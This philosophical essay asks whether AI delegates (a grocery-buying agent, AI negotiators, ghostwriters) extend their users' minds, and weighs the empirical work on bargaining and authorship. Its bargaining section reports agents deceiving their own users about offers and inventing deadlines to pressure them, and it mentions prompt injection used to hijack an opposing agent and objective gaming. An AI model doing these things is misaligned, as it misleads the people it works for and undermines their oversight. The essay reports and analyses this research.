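In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark writes that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises ahead. This is a good reason not to treat every AI tool as an intrusion on an otherwise self-contained mind. But Reko and his app could form a hybrid thinking system as easily as the taxi driver and hers, and we can't tell from Clark's claim which of these systems are good for the people in them.

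Fluid use has its own risks. A skilled driver attends to the road and hardly notices the app, as a carpenter attends to the nail and not the hammer. Philosophers call a tool transparent when its user stops noticing it in this way. Designers often aim for transparency, and some philosophers have held that a tool must be transparent to be part of someone's mind. Wheeler (2019), in *The Reappearing Tool*, argues that AI-based devices raise problems about knowledge that should make us reconsider this aim in some cases. The taxi driver, for example, is unlikely to check an app she has stopped noticing. Telakivi and colleagues report that Wheeler suggests stepping back from extended to embedded cognition in certain risky cases.

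This is odd advice if a device either is or isn't part of someone's mind, because being careful can't change which is true. It makes more sense as advice to designers. If only transparent tools can be parts of a mind, a designer could keep the navigation app outside the driver's mind by making it more noticeable, perhaps by having it show three routes and wait for her to choose. However, Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, reject both the transparency requirement and the idea that how a tool feels in use can settle whether it is part of the mind. Defenders of the requirement answer that a person can attend to an object and still be using it transparently. If either side is right, the extra choices might make the driver more careful without making the app any less a part of her.

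Telakivi and colleagues answer Wheeler by citing Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, who argue in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024) that the biggest open questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation stay the same whether we call a device part of the mind or an influence on it. Reko's case supports this, since he would be no better off if we reclassified his app.

But the same chapter describes a case where the category does seem to matter. A recruitment consultant relies on an AI system to assess candidates, and it turns out to discriminate. Clowes and colleagues suggest that on the embedded view, we focus on the developer, whose opaque software influenced her. On the extended view, the biased decisions came from her own extended thinking, and we normally hold people responsible for what their thinking produces. The two points are compatible, because both views can face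 the same questions and answer them differently. But the difference is probably smaller than the example suggests, because someone who holds the embedded view can still blame a consultant for trusting software she didn't understand.

Privacy raises a practical problem for the extended view. If Otto kept his notes on a company's servers and they were part of his mind, an employee who read them would be reading his thoughts. Orestis Palermos proposes that only the person whose mind extends into such files should have access to them. Clowes and colleagues object that a company can't tell which files qualify without studying how someone uses them, which would invade the privacy the rule is meant to protect.

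Hernández-Orallo and Vold see a danger in describing a person and an AI system as an extended human. If a rule forbids autonomous systems or requires human supervision, a company could put a person in front of the software, call the combination an extended human and leave the responsibility with that person. A doctor who signs whatever a diagnosis program proposes might satisfy such a rule on paper, although in their notation she would be much closer to A←E than to A[E].

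## The grocery-buying agent: what changes when the extension optimizes

Joan's delegate also does her food shopping. It has her budget and two years of receipts, and every Thursday it compares several online shops, fills a basket and pays. She used to check each order before it paid, but the orders were fine, so in the spring she told it to stop asking. Unlike a doctor who signs whatever a diagnosis program proposes, she now doesn't see what the delegate chose until she unpacks the bags.

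A defender of extended agency can still argue that the delegate is part of what acts when Joan shops this way:

1. Suppose something outside a person does a job that would count as part of her acting if it went on in her head, and it is tied to her as closely as Otto's notebook is to him. Then it is part of what acts when she acts.
2. If Joan shopped in person, turning what she wants into a choice of products would be part of her acting.
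3. The delegate does this job, guided by what she wants.
4. The delegate is tied to Joan as closely as the notebook is to Otto, because it meets the same four conditions.
5. So the delegate is part of what acts when Joan shops through it.

The argument is valid, and it doesn't depend on how the delegate feels to use or on a causal connection alone. Its first premise applies the parity principle to acting as well as thinking. Anyone who holds the embedded view will reject that premise, as will anyone who agrees with Hernández-Orallo and Vold that an extender can't act on its own. Someone who accepts the premise still has to show that the third and fourth premises are true of the delegates people actually use.

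### The four conditions, applied to a delegate

The delegate meets the first condition, constant use, about as well as the notebook does, because Joan rarely buys food without it. It covers only one part of her life, but Clark and Chalmers allowed for that with their example of the waiter.

Easy access is harder to judge, because it depends on what Joan wants to know. She can find out within seconds what the delegate ordered, but she can't look up how it weighs a lower price against a better brand, because the model does that weighing and the memory file doesn't record it. If she asks, the model will generate an explanation that may be wrong. This probably isn't a serious failure, because Inga can't inspect how her own brain weighs price against brand either, and her explanation might also be wrong.

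The third condition is automatic endorsement. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, quotes Clark and two co-authors as saying that people must rely on a mind-extending technology as unreflectively as they do on their own memory. Joan now accepts her grocery orders this way.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that nobody should automatically endorse what a language model says. Their evidence includes a 2024 finding that models asked how sure they were mostly gave figures between 80 and 100%, whether or not they were right. They also say that automatic endorsement is the main way teams of people and AI systems go wrong. Someone who uses a language model well will therefore check its output, so her use of it doesn't meet the third condition, automatic endorsement. They conclude that she consults the model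 and that it doesn't extend her mind in the classical sense. They prefer Hernández-Orallo and Vold's category of AI extenders, which doesn't require automatic endorsement.

The evidence may soon be out of date. Margondai and colleagues note that most experiments on such teams predate the leading language models. But their argument depends only on the claim that a model's output should be checked more than Otto's notebook, which is still plausible.

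It is less clear that the argument counts against extension. The third condition describes what a person does, whether or not it is wise. Joan accepts every order without looking, so she meets the condition. By the classical test, the less carefully a principal uses her delegate, the closer it comes to being part of her. A defender can accept this, because Inga's memory is part of her mind even if she trusts it too much. But then the condition is a poor guide to how anyone should want to use a delegate.

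Dropping the condition would let careful users qualify again, and the case of Dotto, who never trusts the names he correctly remembers, is some reason to drop it. The fourth condition, past endorsement, would then matter more, and this is where the delegate differs most from the notebook. Otto accepted the museum's address before he wrote it down, whereas Joan accepted only an arrangement for buying groceries. She has never considered this week's coffee, so she can't have endorsed it, and her general permission looks more like the one Elsa gave the demon in Gertler's example.

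### Endorsing an act, a policy or a result

Joan could endorse a purchase at three times. She could approve the particular order before the delegate pays for it. She could approve a policy in advance, such as "buy good coffee and don't overpay". Or she could look at the order afterwards, knowing all the relevant facts, and be content with it.

Approving each act comes closest to what Otto did, but people who are asked too often may approve by reflex. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes how Claude Code, a coding tool, addresses this with a mode in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before anything happens, and can still step in later. Anthropic says users tend to most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. That may be true of programmers, who can recognize a bad plan, but a shopper who reads "restock coffee, rice and eggs, about $40" has very little to judge.

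Policies differ in how much they leave the delegate to decide. "Order one bag of this brand every second Thursday" leaves little, like a standing order at the bank, whereas "buy good coffee and don't overpay" leaves most of the decision to the delegate. The students' reaction to the unreviewed email showed that someone can endorse a policy without endorsing everything that complies with it.

If Joan endorses a purchase only afterwards, her endorsement comes too late to satisfy the fourth condition, since Otto accepted the address before he relied on it. It is often better evidence of whether the purchase reflected her judgement, because by then she can see what her policy led to. But it can also mislead, because she may accept a purchase when returning it is a nuisance, and she can judge only what she sees or what the delegate tells her.

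### A cheaper bag of coffee

Suppose Joan cares about the quality of her coffee, its price and whether she objects to the supplier. She objects to one supplier because it mistreats the people who pick its beans. Measured in dollars, a bag is worth this much to her:

quality − price − 4 if she objects to the supplier

The 4 means that she would pay up to $4 more to avoid such a supplier. But the shop she used to visit didn't stock that supplier's coffee, so her receipts contain no trace of the objection. From them, the delegate has learned to maximise only this:

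quality − price

On Thursday it finds two bags.

| | Quality | Price | Does Joan object? | Score for the delegate | Value to Joan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 6 | No | 4 | 4 |
| Option B | 10 | 4 | Yes | 6 | 2 |

The delegate buys B because 6 is more than 4. Joan gets a bag worth 2 to her instead of one worth 4. She loses 2, even though her bank statement makes it look as if she saved $2.

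The delegate will choose the objectionable bag, B, whenever it is at all better on quality and price combined, but Joan would want it only if it were better by more than $4. When B's advantage is smaller than that, the delegate chooses wrongly, and Joan loses $4 minus the advantage. If B were as good as A and ten cents cheaper, she would lose $3.90. Her loss can't exceed $4 here because the delegate's formula leaves out only her $4 objection to B. If it had left out an allergy, her loss could be far greater.

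A notebook can also contain a mistake, like the wrong museum address in Twin Otto's. That mistake doesn't affect his other entries or make him more likely to go to the museum.

Leaving a value out of a delegate's objective is different because the delegate searches for the option that scores best. Suppose 20 equally good bags are on sale, and one comes from a supplier Joan objects to. A delegate that picked at random would choose that bag one time in 20. But if the supplier can undercut everyone else because it pays its pickers so little, a delegate that ranks the bags by quality minus price will choose it every time. What people object to in a supplier is often also what makes it cheap, so a search for low prices tends to find the options that sacrifice the value the delegate has not learned. If Joan objected instead to suppliers with ugly logos, and logos had no connection to price, the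 delegate would choose their bags about as often as chance predicts.

The problem can get worse when the delegate can search more widely. The omission does Joan no harm at a shop that stocks only A, but it harms her once the delegate can find B elsewhere. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) makes a related point about companies that let agents bargain with suppliers too small to be worth a manager's time. Automation can spread both the gains and any systematic error across all those transactions.

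Oliveira gives a more vivid example from an experiment by David Ha, in which a program had to design a two-legged robot that could get from one point to another. The program made the robot so tall that it could reach the second point by falling over. This met the objective Ha had set, but he had wanted the robot to walk.

Otto could also write a bad rule in his notebook, such as "always buy the cheapest coffee". But he would read it in the shop with the bag in his hand, and might still decide against it because the supplier's name reminded him of something else he values. Joan can't reconsider in this way when the delegate shops without her on a Thursday night.

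### Whose objective explains the purchase?

The example supports an objection to the third premise, that what Joan wants guides the delegate. Her wants explain why she received coffee and why it was good, but not why she received B, because they favoured A. To explain that, we have to cite an objective that isn't hers. A person who acts on a false belief still acts on her own belief, but nothing in Joan's mind, not even a false belief, favoured B over A.

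Joan didn't write the objective either. Her receipts contributed to it, but so did the training that determined how the model interprets a phrase like "good coffee". The company that provides the delegate chose how to train it and what standing instructions to give it. This is independent optimization, a search for whatever scores well on an objective that may differ from the principal's. According to this objection, the delegate searches on Joan's behalf, but her own agency ends when the search begins.

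The objection doesn't require the provider to have bad intentions, but bad intentions make it stronger. Erler and Müller (2025) point out in *AI as IA* that a company could deliberately program an AI advisor to nudge people towards choices that benefit the company or its business partners.

It also applies to purchases Joan likes. If B had sold out that Thursday, the delegate would have bought A, and she would have been content. But it would have bought A for the same reason it bought B, and would have switched back as soon as B was in stock. If a choice agrees with Joan's values only because of what is in stock, her values probably don't guide it.

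### What happens when agents bargain for people

The objection assumes that the model's contribution to a delegate's choices is substantial. Researchers have begun to measure it, mostly in bargaining.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company set up among 69 of its employees in San Francisco in December 2025. Its model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would buy or sell, at what prices, and what negotiating style they wanted. It then traded for them over the office messaging system, with a budget of $100 per person. Nobody could step in or approve a deal. The company ran four copies of the market at the same time and honoured the deals from one. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

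In two of the four runs, including the one whose deals were honoured, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

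By contrast, asking for friendly or aggressive bargaining had no clear effect of its own. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. The agents did follow at least some instructions about style. When one employee asked his to talk like an exasperated cowboy, it did.

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model had produced which result, 17 of them preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

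This is too strong for the evidence, because the differences were too small to be statistically significant. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model to reach the usual threshold, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. The runs also produced different sets of goods, and someone might reasonably prefer the set with the lamp she wanted, even if she had overpaid for it by $2. Still, the participants saw the results of all four runs side by side, while an ordinary principal like Joan sees only one and has no record of what a better delegate would have paid. If gaps in quality between agents persist, they will also affect more than individual shoppers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with more resources could come to dominate others through their agents, though it also expects agents to give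 people more power against online platforms.

A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), tested how well an agent can represent someone after a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading tastes, and ranked ten books. The agent and its principal agreed on which of any two of those books was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But the agents' limited knowledge of the participants held the market back more than the way they traded did. When Anthropic re-ran the market dozens of times, changing the model affected the negotiations more than changing the instructions did.

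Both studies tested a company's own models on its own staff, and other evidence points the other way. Anthropic notes that its finding about instructions is somewhat in tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that how people prompt their agents does affect the agents' performance. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people could refine their prompts repeatedly over about 120,000 negotiations. The paper reports that some prompting techniques worked in ways that ordinary negotiation theory doesn't explain, including prompt injection, or planting text that hijacks the other side's agent. A principal who puts in that much work probably influences the outcome more than one who chats for ten minutes, but Joan is more like the latter.

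An agent can match the result its principal would have got and still bargain differently from her. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o, a model since superseded, could do as well as people overall. But people tended to look for a fair exchange, while the agents made concessions to get their proposals accepted. An agent might buy a sofa for the same $200 that its stubborn principal would have paid, but without annoying the seller as she would have.

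Joan could stay more closely involved. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, studied this in 11,200 simulated negotiations, using eight models and seven games. In one version, the agent received a written description of what its user wanted and then bargained alone. In the other, it had to ask the user what they wanted, could consult them along the way, and needed their consent to the final deal. Parties whose user was involved earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was largest in a simple haggle over one price and was not significant in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods.

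The gain depended on what the users contributed. When they sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", it disappeared. When they answered properly at the start and passively after that, the gain was 7.0%, about half its full size. This suggests that approving deals by reflex adds nothing to the payout, while a good conversation beforehand adds a lot.

But when users were more closely involved, agents misled them or put unjustified pressure on them in 14.3% of games. One told its user that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit. This figure has no baseline, because an agent that bargains alone has no user to mislead. But misconduct towards the other side also roughly doubled when a user was present. Neither kind of misconduct was correlated with the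 payout, so a user who checked only the final price would not have caught it.

Language models played the users in these games and classified the agents' conduct, so the rates may differ with real people. The study still shows a weakness in act-by-act approval. If Joan approves a deal because her delegate has misreported it, she has endorsed a different deal from the one she gets.

### Habits that nobody chose

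A defender of extension can accept all of this and reply that many processes in Joan's own head also optimize without her say. Before she had a delegate, she bought the same yellow tin of coffee every week, a habit she never decided to form. An advertisement may have started it, and she kept buying the coffee because it was cheap and tasted good. Suppose she would have objected to the supplier on reflection. The habit left out that objection just as the delegate's formula does, and it explains the purchase just as well. Yet nobody would say that something other than Joan bought the coffee. Her brain also controls how she walks down the aisle, roughly by saving effort, again without her say.

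The reply defeats any version of the objection according to which a process must be separate from Joan if it optimizes for something she didn't choose. To show that the delegate is part of her, the defender also has to rule out other differences between the delegate and the habit, such as how easily Joan can correct them, whether they respond to her reasons and where they came from.

The delegate is easier to correct than Joan's own habits. She can tell it tonight that she won't buy from suppliers who mistreat their pickers, and if it works properly, it will count the missing 4 from next Thursday. She might keep reaching for the yellow tin for weeks after deciding to stop. Oliveira thinks continued control is essential when people couple themselves to AI. He lists only three classical conditions, leaving out past endorsement, and adds maintainability, which requires the person to keep evaluating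 whether the resource still meets the other conditions and to be able to switch it off.

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't identify the parts of a person. Joan could correct or dismiss Ruth, the lawyer who sold her house, but that didn't make Ruth part of her, and she can't switch off her own memory, which is part of her. Maintainability also conflicts with automatic endorsement, unless Joan trusts the delegate from day to day and reviews it only now and then. She also has to notice a mistake before she can correct it, which is hard when the mistake looks like a saving. Oliveira cites research suggesting that music recommendation systems can change people's tastes even though nobody designed them to. If a year of the delegate's orders wore away Joan's objection to the supplier, she would find nothing to correct when she reviewed its choices.

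Responsiveness to reasons separates the two cases better. Suppose a friend tells Joan over lunch on Wednesday that the supplier of the yellow tin locks its pickers in at night. On Thursday, she might reach for the tin and then stop, because the habit and the memory of that lunch are in the same head. The delegate has no access to that memory, so it will order the tin unless Joan thinks to tell it what her friend said. One agent in Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste well, but it lacked a fact that would have stopped him at once.

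This is only a difference of degree. Habits can be stubborn, as when someone sets off for an office they left years ago, and a delegate that read all of Joan's messages might learn about the supplier before she did. A good human assistant might respond to Joan's reasons better than the habit or the delegate, and would still be a separate person. So responsiveness to her reasons doesn't settle what is part of Joan. It is a better guide to whether a delegate extends her agency or replaces it, since that depends on whether the result reflects her aims and judgement. If the delegate would have stopped buying B once Joan had reason to avoid it, its shopping extends her agency much as a good habit does, but if it would have kept buying B, it has decided for her on a matter she had a view about.

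The remaining difference is that Joan's habits grew out of her own life, while a company trained the model behind her delegate. But her taste for the yellow tin may also have come from outside, through an advertisement, and even strict critics accept the factory-made silicon circuit as part of Diva's thinking. An act that starts in Joan's own brain isn't necessarily fully hers, either. Erler and Müller discuss devices that carry out commands read from the brain, and ask whether an automatic thought that the user barely controls could trigger such a device. If it did, we might well hesitate to hold the user fully responsible for the result.

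Origin matters more as a reason for suspicion. Nobody profits from how evolution shaped Joan's appetite, but a provider may take a fee on what she buys and can keep adjusting the delegate after she has come to trust it. That gives her a reason to check for errors that earn the provider money, though the delegate's other choices might still be as good as her own.

### Whether borrowed judgement is authentic

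Joan's objection to the supplier is a small moral commitment. When she handed the shopping to the agent, she also gave up a weekly chance to act on it.

Erler and Müller consider a similar worry about AI systems that give moral advice. Some philosophers have proposed an advisor that would work out what a person's stated values imply in a given situation. (Joan's delegate could have used one, but she never stated the value that mattered.) The authenticity objection is that such an advisor would provide only an imitation of moral reasoning, even if its advice were always sound, because the user would receive the conclusion without reasoning her way to it. Her own ability to reason might then weaken from lack of practice.

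One answer is that people don't have to value making every decision themselves. Erler and Müller imagine Theodore, who wants a decent pension but doesn't want to learn about investing. Nobody should criticise him for leaving his savings to a trusted advisor, human or artificial, and the same goes for most of Joan's grocery choices. They admit this answer is less persuasive for morality. Someone who defers to a device on every serious moral choice, and can only repeat its rationale when asked for his own, has arguably failed to develop an important part of himself.

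The extended mind thesis offers another answer. If Theodore always has his moral advisor on his phone and always accepts its advice without hesitation, the advisor meets Clark's conditions. If the advisor is part of his mind, he is reasoning authentically whenever it reasons. Erler and Müller think the main weakness of this reply is that it depends on a controversial thesis.

The reply has problems even if the thesis is true. It works only because Theodore accepts the advice without hesitation, which is what bothered the critic. It also seems to imply that he would become a less authentic reasoner if he began to argue with the device. The reply doesn't help with the loss of skill either. If his phone broke, Theodore would be as helpless with a moral problem as the critic feared, whether or not he had also lost part of his mind. A defender would still have to show that the combination of Theodore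 and his phone is Theodore, as Miyazono objected in the case of Otto and his notebook.

Erler and Müller put more weight on the fact that an advisor doesn't have to replace anyone's judgement. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed one that would question the user, as Socrates did, until she reached a sounder view herself. A simpler device might only warn her that she is too tired to decide well. Even an advisor that recommends an answer can give its reasons and leave her free to reject them.

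A delegate could handle Joan's groceries in the same spirit, telling her that B is $2 cheaper than A, naming the supplier and asking which she wants. But it has never learned of her objection, so it doesn't know to ask about the coffee rather than the rice or the eggs. If it asks about all of them, she will probably soon stop reading the questions.

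## The ghostwritten message: who is the author of what an AI writes in your name

Joan's former neighbour Maureen has lost her husband, Frank. Joan's delegate finds the news in her inbox and drafts a condolence letter in Joan's style, learned from years of her sent mail. The letter mentions the ladder Frank lent her when her gutter came down, a detail from an old email thanking him. Joan glances at the draft in a supermarket queue and taps "send". The following week, under a standing permission, the delegate writes to Maureen again to invite her to lunch, and Joan doesn't see that message. Maureen replies that the line about the ladder made her cry, but it is not obvious whom she should thank for it.

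### Four meanings of "author"

The author of a text may be whoever had the idea, whoever chose the words, whoever approved it or whoever answers for it. When Joan writes a letter herself, she is all four. Ghostwriting splits these roles between people. A politician may tell a speechwriter what she wants to say, let him choose the words, approve his draft and answer for the speech.

The delegate thought of mentioning the ladder in the condolence letter and chose the words. Joan approved the text, though only barely, and she will have to answer for it if the ladder turns out to have belonged to Frank's brother. She didn't approve the text of the lunch invitation; she had only given the delegate permission to send notes of that kind. But if Maureen arrives at one o'clock, Joan can hardly deny that Maureen was invited.

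Medical journals have a rule that covers all four meanings. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. An author must have contributed significantly to the conception or analysis, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version and accepted responsibility for the work. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues apply the rule to language models in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*. They think a model can arguably meet the requirements on conception and drafting. It might also produce some form of approval, but not the kind that lets others hold a researcher to account, and it can't take responsibility.

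By this standard, the condolence letter has no author. The delegate doesn't meet the requirements of approval and responsibility, and Joan didn't come up with the idea or the words. That seems odd when her name is at the bottom, but the journals' rule exists to stop people from taking credit for research they didn't do, while a signature on a letter mainly shows who stands behind it. Whether the reader also cares who composed the letter depends on the message. Nobody minds who worded a refund request, but Maureen probably does care whether Joan remembered the ladder.

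### Midtended cognition

It can also be unclear whether someone had an idea herself. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a speaker at a conference who finds the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't think of the word to criticize his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", which is the word she wanted, and she finishes her sentence with it.

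Generative AI could play the colleague's role, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the result "midtended", between intended and extended. They say midtention occurs when a generative system's contribution becomes a constitutive part of how a person intentionally produces something, and she keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result.

Midtention differs from intended creation in where the intention comes from. On the standard account of action, a person has a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it before she acts, and both are in her own mind. The speaker wanted to criticise Deleuze's prose, but she did not intend to say "abstruse" until someone else said it.

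AI ghostwriting differs from cognitive extension because the outside resource makes suggestions. Otto's notebook makes none, and although a potter's clay affects what she makes, all the purposes are hers. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare generative AI to clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. They don't think this makes the AI a partner, because they don't consider such systems autonomous agents. The systems produce text with a purposeful structure learned from people who had purposes.

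Midtention also requires the system's contributions to be small, such as single words or notes, and to come while the person is still working out what she means. When a system hands over a whole sentence or a complete text, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo class the exchange as conversation. Neither message to Maureen is midtended, because the delegate produced a finished text in both cases. If Joan had typed "I'll always remember Frank's" and the software had suggested "ladder", that might have counted as midtention. The concept therefore fits autocomplete better than most of what a delegate does. It may also fit a case in *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026), in which a researcher who speaks through an electronic device trained a model on his own communication and used its suggestions in everyday speech for several months.

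The definition doesn't explain the hardest step, which is how a causal contribution becomes a constitutive one. A colleague's word may cause the speaker to finish her sentence as she does, but the pencil example showed that a cause need not be a constituent. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo are more helpful on why people adopt suggestions. A person may accept a word because she would have found it herself with a clearer head, or out of laziness, or out of fear that her own version would be worse, and only the first reason does much to make the word hers.

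Even that reason can be too weak, as another of their examples shows. A diner is hesitating over a long wine list when her AI glasses whisper the name of a wine that suits her taste and her fish. She might well have picked it if she had noticed it on the list. But she might equally have picked either of two others, and the maker of this one had paid for the recommendation. The suggestion can therefore settle a choice that was hers to make, even if it is something she would have chosen.

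### Signing without owning

The definition requires a sense of authorship, so it matters whether people feel they are the author of what an AI writes for them. In July 2022, Draxler and colleagues asked 30 native English speakers to imagine they were visiting New York and produce postcards to a friend. Each participant wrote one postcard themselves, changed up to 30 words of one that GPT-3 had generated, chose one from three generated texts, and simply received a fourth. They then posted all four on a website and filled in a blank field for the author.

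For each postcard, participants marked on a scale whether the text should belong to them or to the AI. They leaned significantly further towards the AI for all three assisted postcards than for the one they had written themselves. Yet for each assisted method, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author, alone or alongside someone else, and most gave only their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people don't regard themselves as the owners of the text but don't credit the AI either.

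This is not necessarily dishonest. Someone who thinks the words belong to the AI may sign the postcard because she approved it and is sending it. One participant thought it was acceptable not to mention the AI as long as the person reviewed the text first. A less innocent reason was that some participants expected readers to be offended if they learned that the writer hadn't bothered to write. This suggests that readers would take a signature to mean that the signer had chosen the words.

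The effect also depends heavily on how researchers ask. In December 2022, Draxler and colleagues ran a second study with 96 people, who each received two postcards, one supposedly written by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time participants chose the author from a menu that included the AI, and 71 of them (74%) credited it. Many people in the first study may have left the AI out because nothing prompted them to mention it.

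In the second study, 79 people credited the human ghostwriter and 71 credited the AI. Draxler and colleagues call this a large gap and suggest that people exploit machines more readily than they exploit other people. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they report a test statistic of 31.92, but with these totals the test they name can't give a value above 8 and could give one too small to be significant. Participants also felt slightly more ownership of a text when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought the human ghostwriter had, perhaps because they saw the AI as a tool.

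Both studies involved made-up trips, and nobody had to face a friend who had received the postcard. Joan has more at stake with Maureen, which could make her either more or less willing to mention the delegate.

### When the text sounds like you

A delegate that imitates Joan's style might make her feel more like the author. Draxler and colleagues tested this in their first study. They gave half the participants postcards from models they had fine-tuned (trained further) on each person's writing, and falsely told the other half that their postcards were personalised. The two groups showed no significant difference in felt ownership. But each group had only 15 people, and the researchers' analysis favoured "no difference" by a modest 2.4 to 1.

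A larger study, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon's *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), did find a difference. In it, 176 people wrote an email unaided, and a proposal and a cover letter with an AI that suggested one sentence at a time on request. The order of the tasks varied from person to person. On a seven-point scale, felt ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the cover letter than for the email. Half the participants received suggestions adapted to a brief sample of their earlier writing, and they felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the others.

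The overall drop is hard to interpret because the task changed along with the help. People may feel less attached to a business proposal than to an email, whoever writes it. The personalisation figure doesn't have this problem, since both groups did the same tasks. It is probably a better guide than the earlier null result, although one study adapted suggestions for people who were still doing much of the writing and the other supplied whole postcards.

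People also seem to feel more ownership of a text when they put more work into it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that getting people to write longer instructions can increase their sense of ownership. The paper also cites earlier research in which paragraph-long suggestions lowered ownership more than sentence-long ones. If ownership does depend on effort, Joan should feel very little ownership of a letter she read in a supermarket queue.

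But people are poor judges of how much of themselves a text contains. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to do writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. Participants did some tasks alone. For others, they gave a language model the details and edited its draft until it sounded like them. The researchers then compared the texts with software that measures similarity of style.

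Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style more than towards other participants' styles. But the edited drafts were much closer to the model's style than to the person's unaided writing. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than anything the same person had written alone. Participants nevertheless thought the edited drafts represented their style as well as their unaided writing did.

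The comparison isn't perfect, because participants wrote alone on different tasks from those they edited, and an apology may differ from a set of vows. They may also have been judging something the software doesn't measure, such as whether the vows expressed what they felt. Still, they spent at least two minutes on each draft trying to make it their own, whereas Joan decided after a few seconds that the condolence letter sounds just like her, so her impression is weak evidence that it does.

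### Less credit, but no less blame

Maureen thanks Joan for the letter, which Joan's AI wrote. If it had called Frank's death a relief for everyone, Maureen would have been furious with Joan, and "my software wrote it" would have been a poor excuse. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that using a language model reduces the credit a person can earn for a good text but not the blame for a bad one. To deserve credit for a good result, a person must have put in effort, shown talent or made a sacrifice, and a model reduces the effort and talent a text requires. Carelessness can be enough to make someone blameworthy for a bad result they didn't intend, and sending a text unread is just as careless when a model wrote it.

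They call this a credit-blame asymmetry, and they expect it to produce "achievement gaps", in which useful work gets done but nobody can claim it as an achievement. Delegating to people creates the same asymmetry. A host who serves a bought cake deserves little credit if it is delicious, but plenty of blame if she ignored a guest's nut allergy. The baker, however, can take credit for the cake. If a language model deserves no credit, there may be nobody who can take credit for what it writes. The lack of anyone to credit is therefore more distinctive of AI than the asymmetry itself.

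The argument is about what users deserve. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore what they thought users deserve. Each participant read a story about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin had written the post by hand, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with one fine-tuned on Robin's own writing. The post either helped many people or contained harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

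The table gives the change in average ratings compared with the version in which Robin used no AI. It leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled that version.

| | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
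| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Using a standard model significantly reduced Robin's credit in all three countries but didn't significantly reduce the blame in any. British participants blamed Robin significantly more when Robin used either kind of AI. These results support the claim that people judge AI users asymmetrically. Participants also gave more blame for harm than credit for benefit in every version, but Earp and colleagues caution that credit and blame were measured on separate scales, so comparing them directly is questionable.

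Personalisation restored much of the lost credit. In Britain, the United States and Singapore, Robin earned 14 to 18 points more with the personalised model than with the standard one. Robin's average credit in those countries was still lower than for writing by hand, but not significantly so. In China, the five-point difference between the two models was not significant. The kind of model made little difference to blame. Chinese participants blamed Robin about five points more for using the personalised one, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for attitudes to technology and experience with it.

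Some participants explained that the personalised model drew on Robin's own work, and one contrasted this with text "statistically derived from the masses". But fine-tuning adjusts a model already trained on many other people's writing, so participants may have overestimated Robin's contribution. Robin also carelessly skimmed the post before publishing it in every version of the story, so we don't know how much people would blame someone who had checked every claim and still missed an error.

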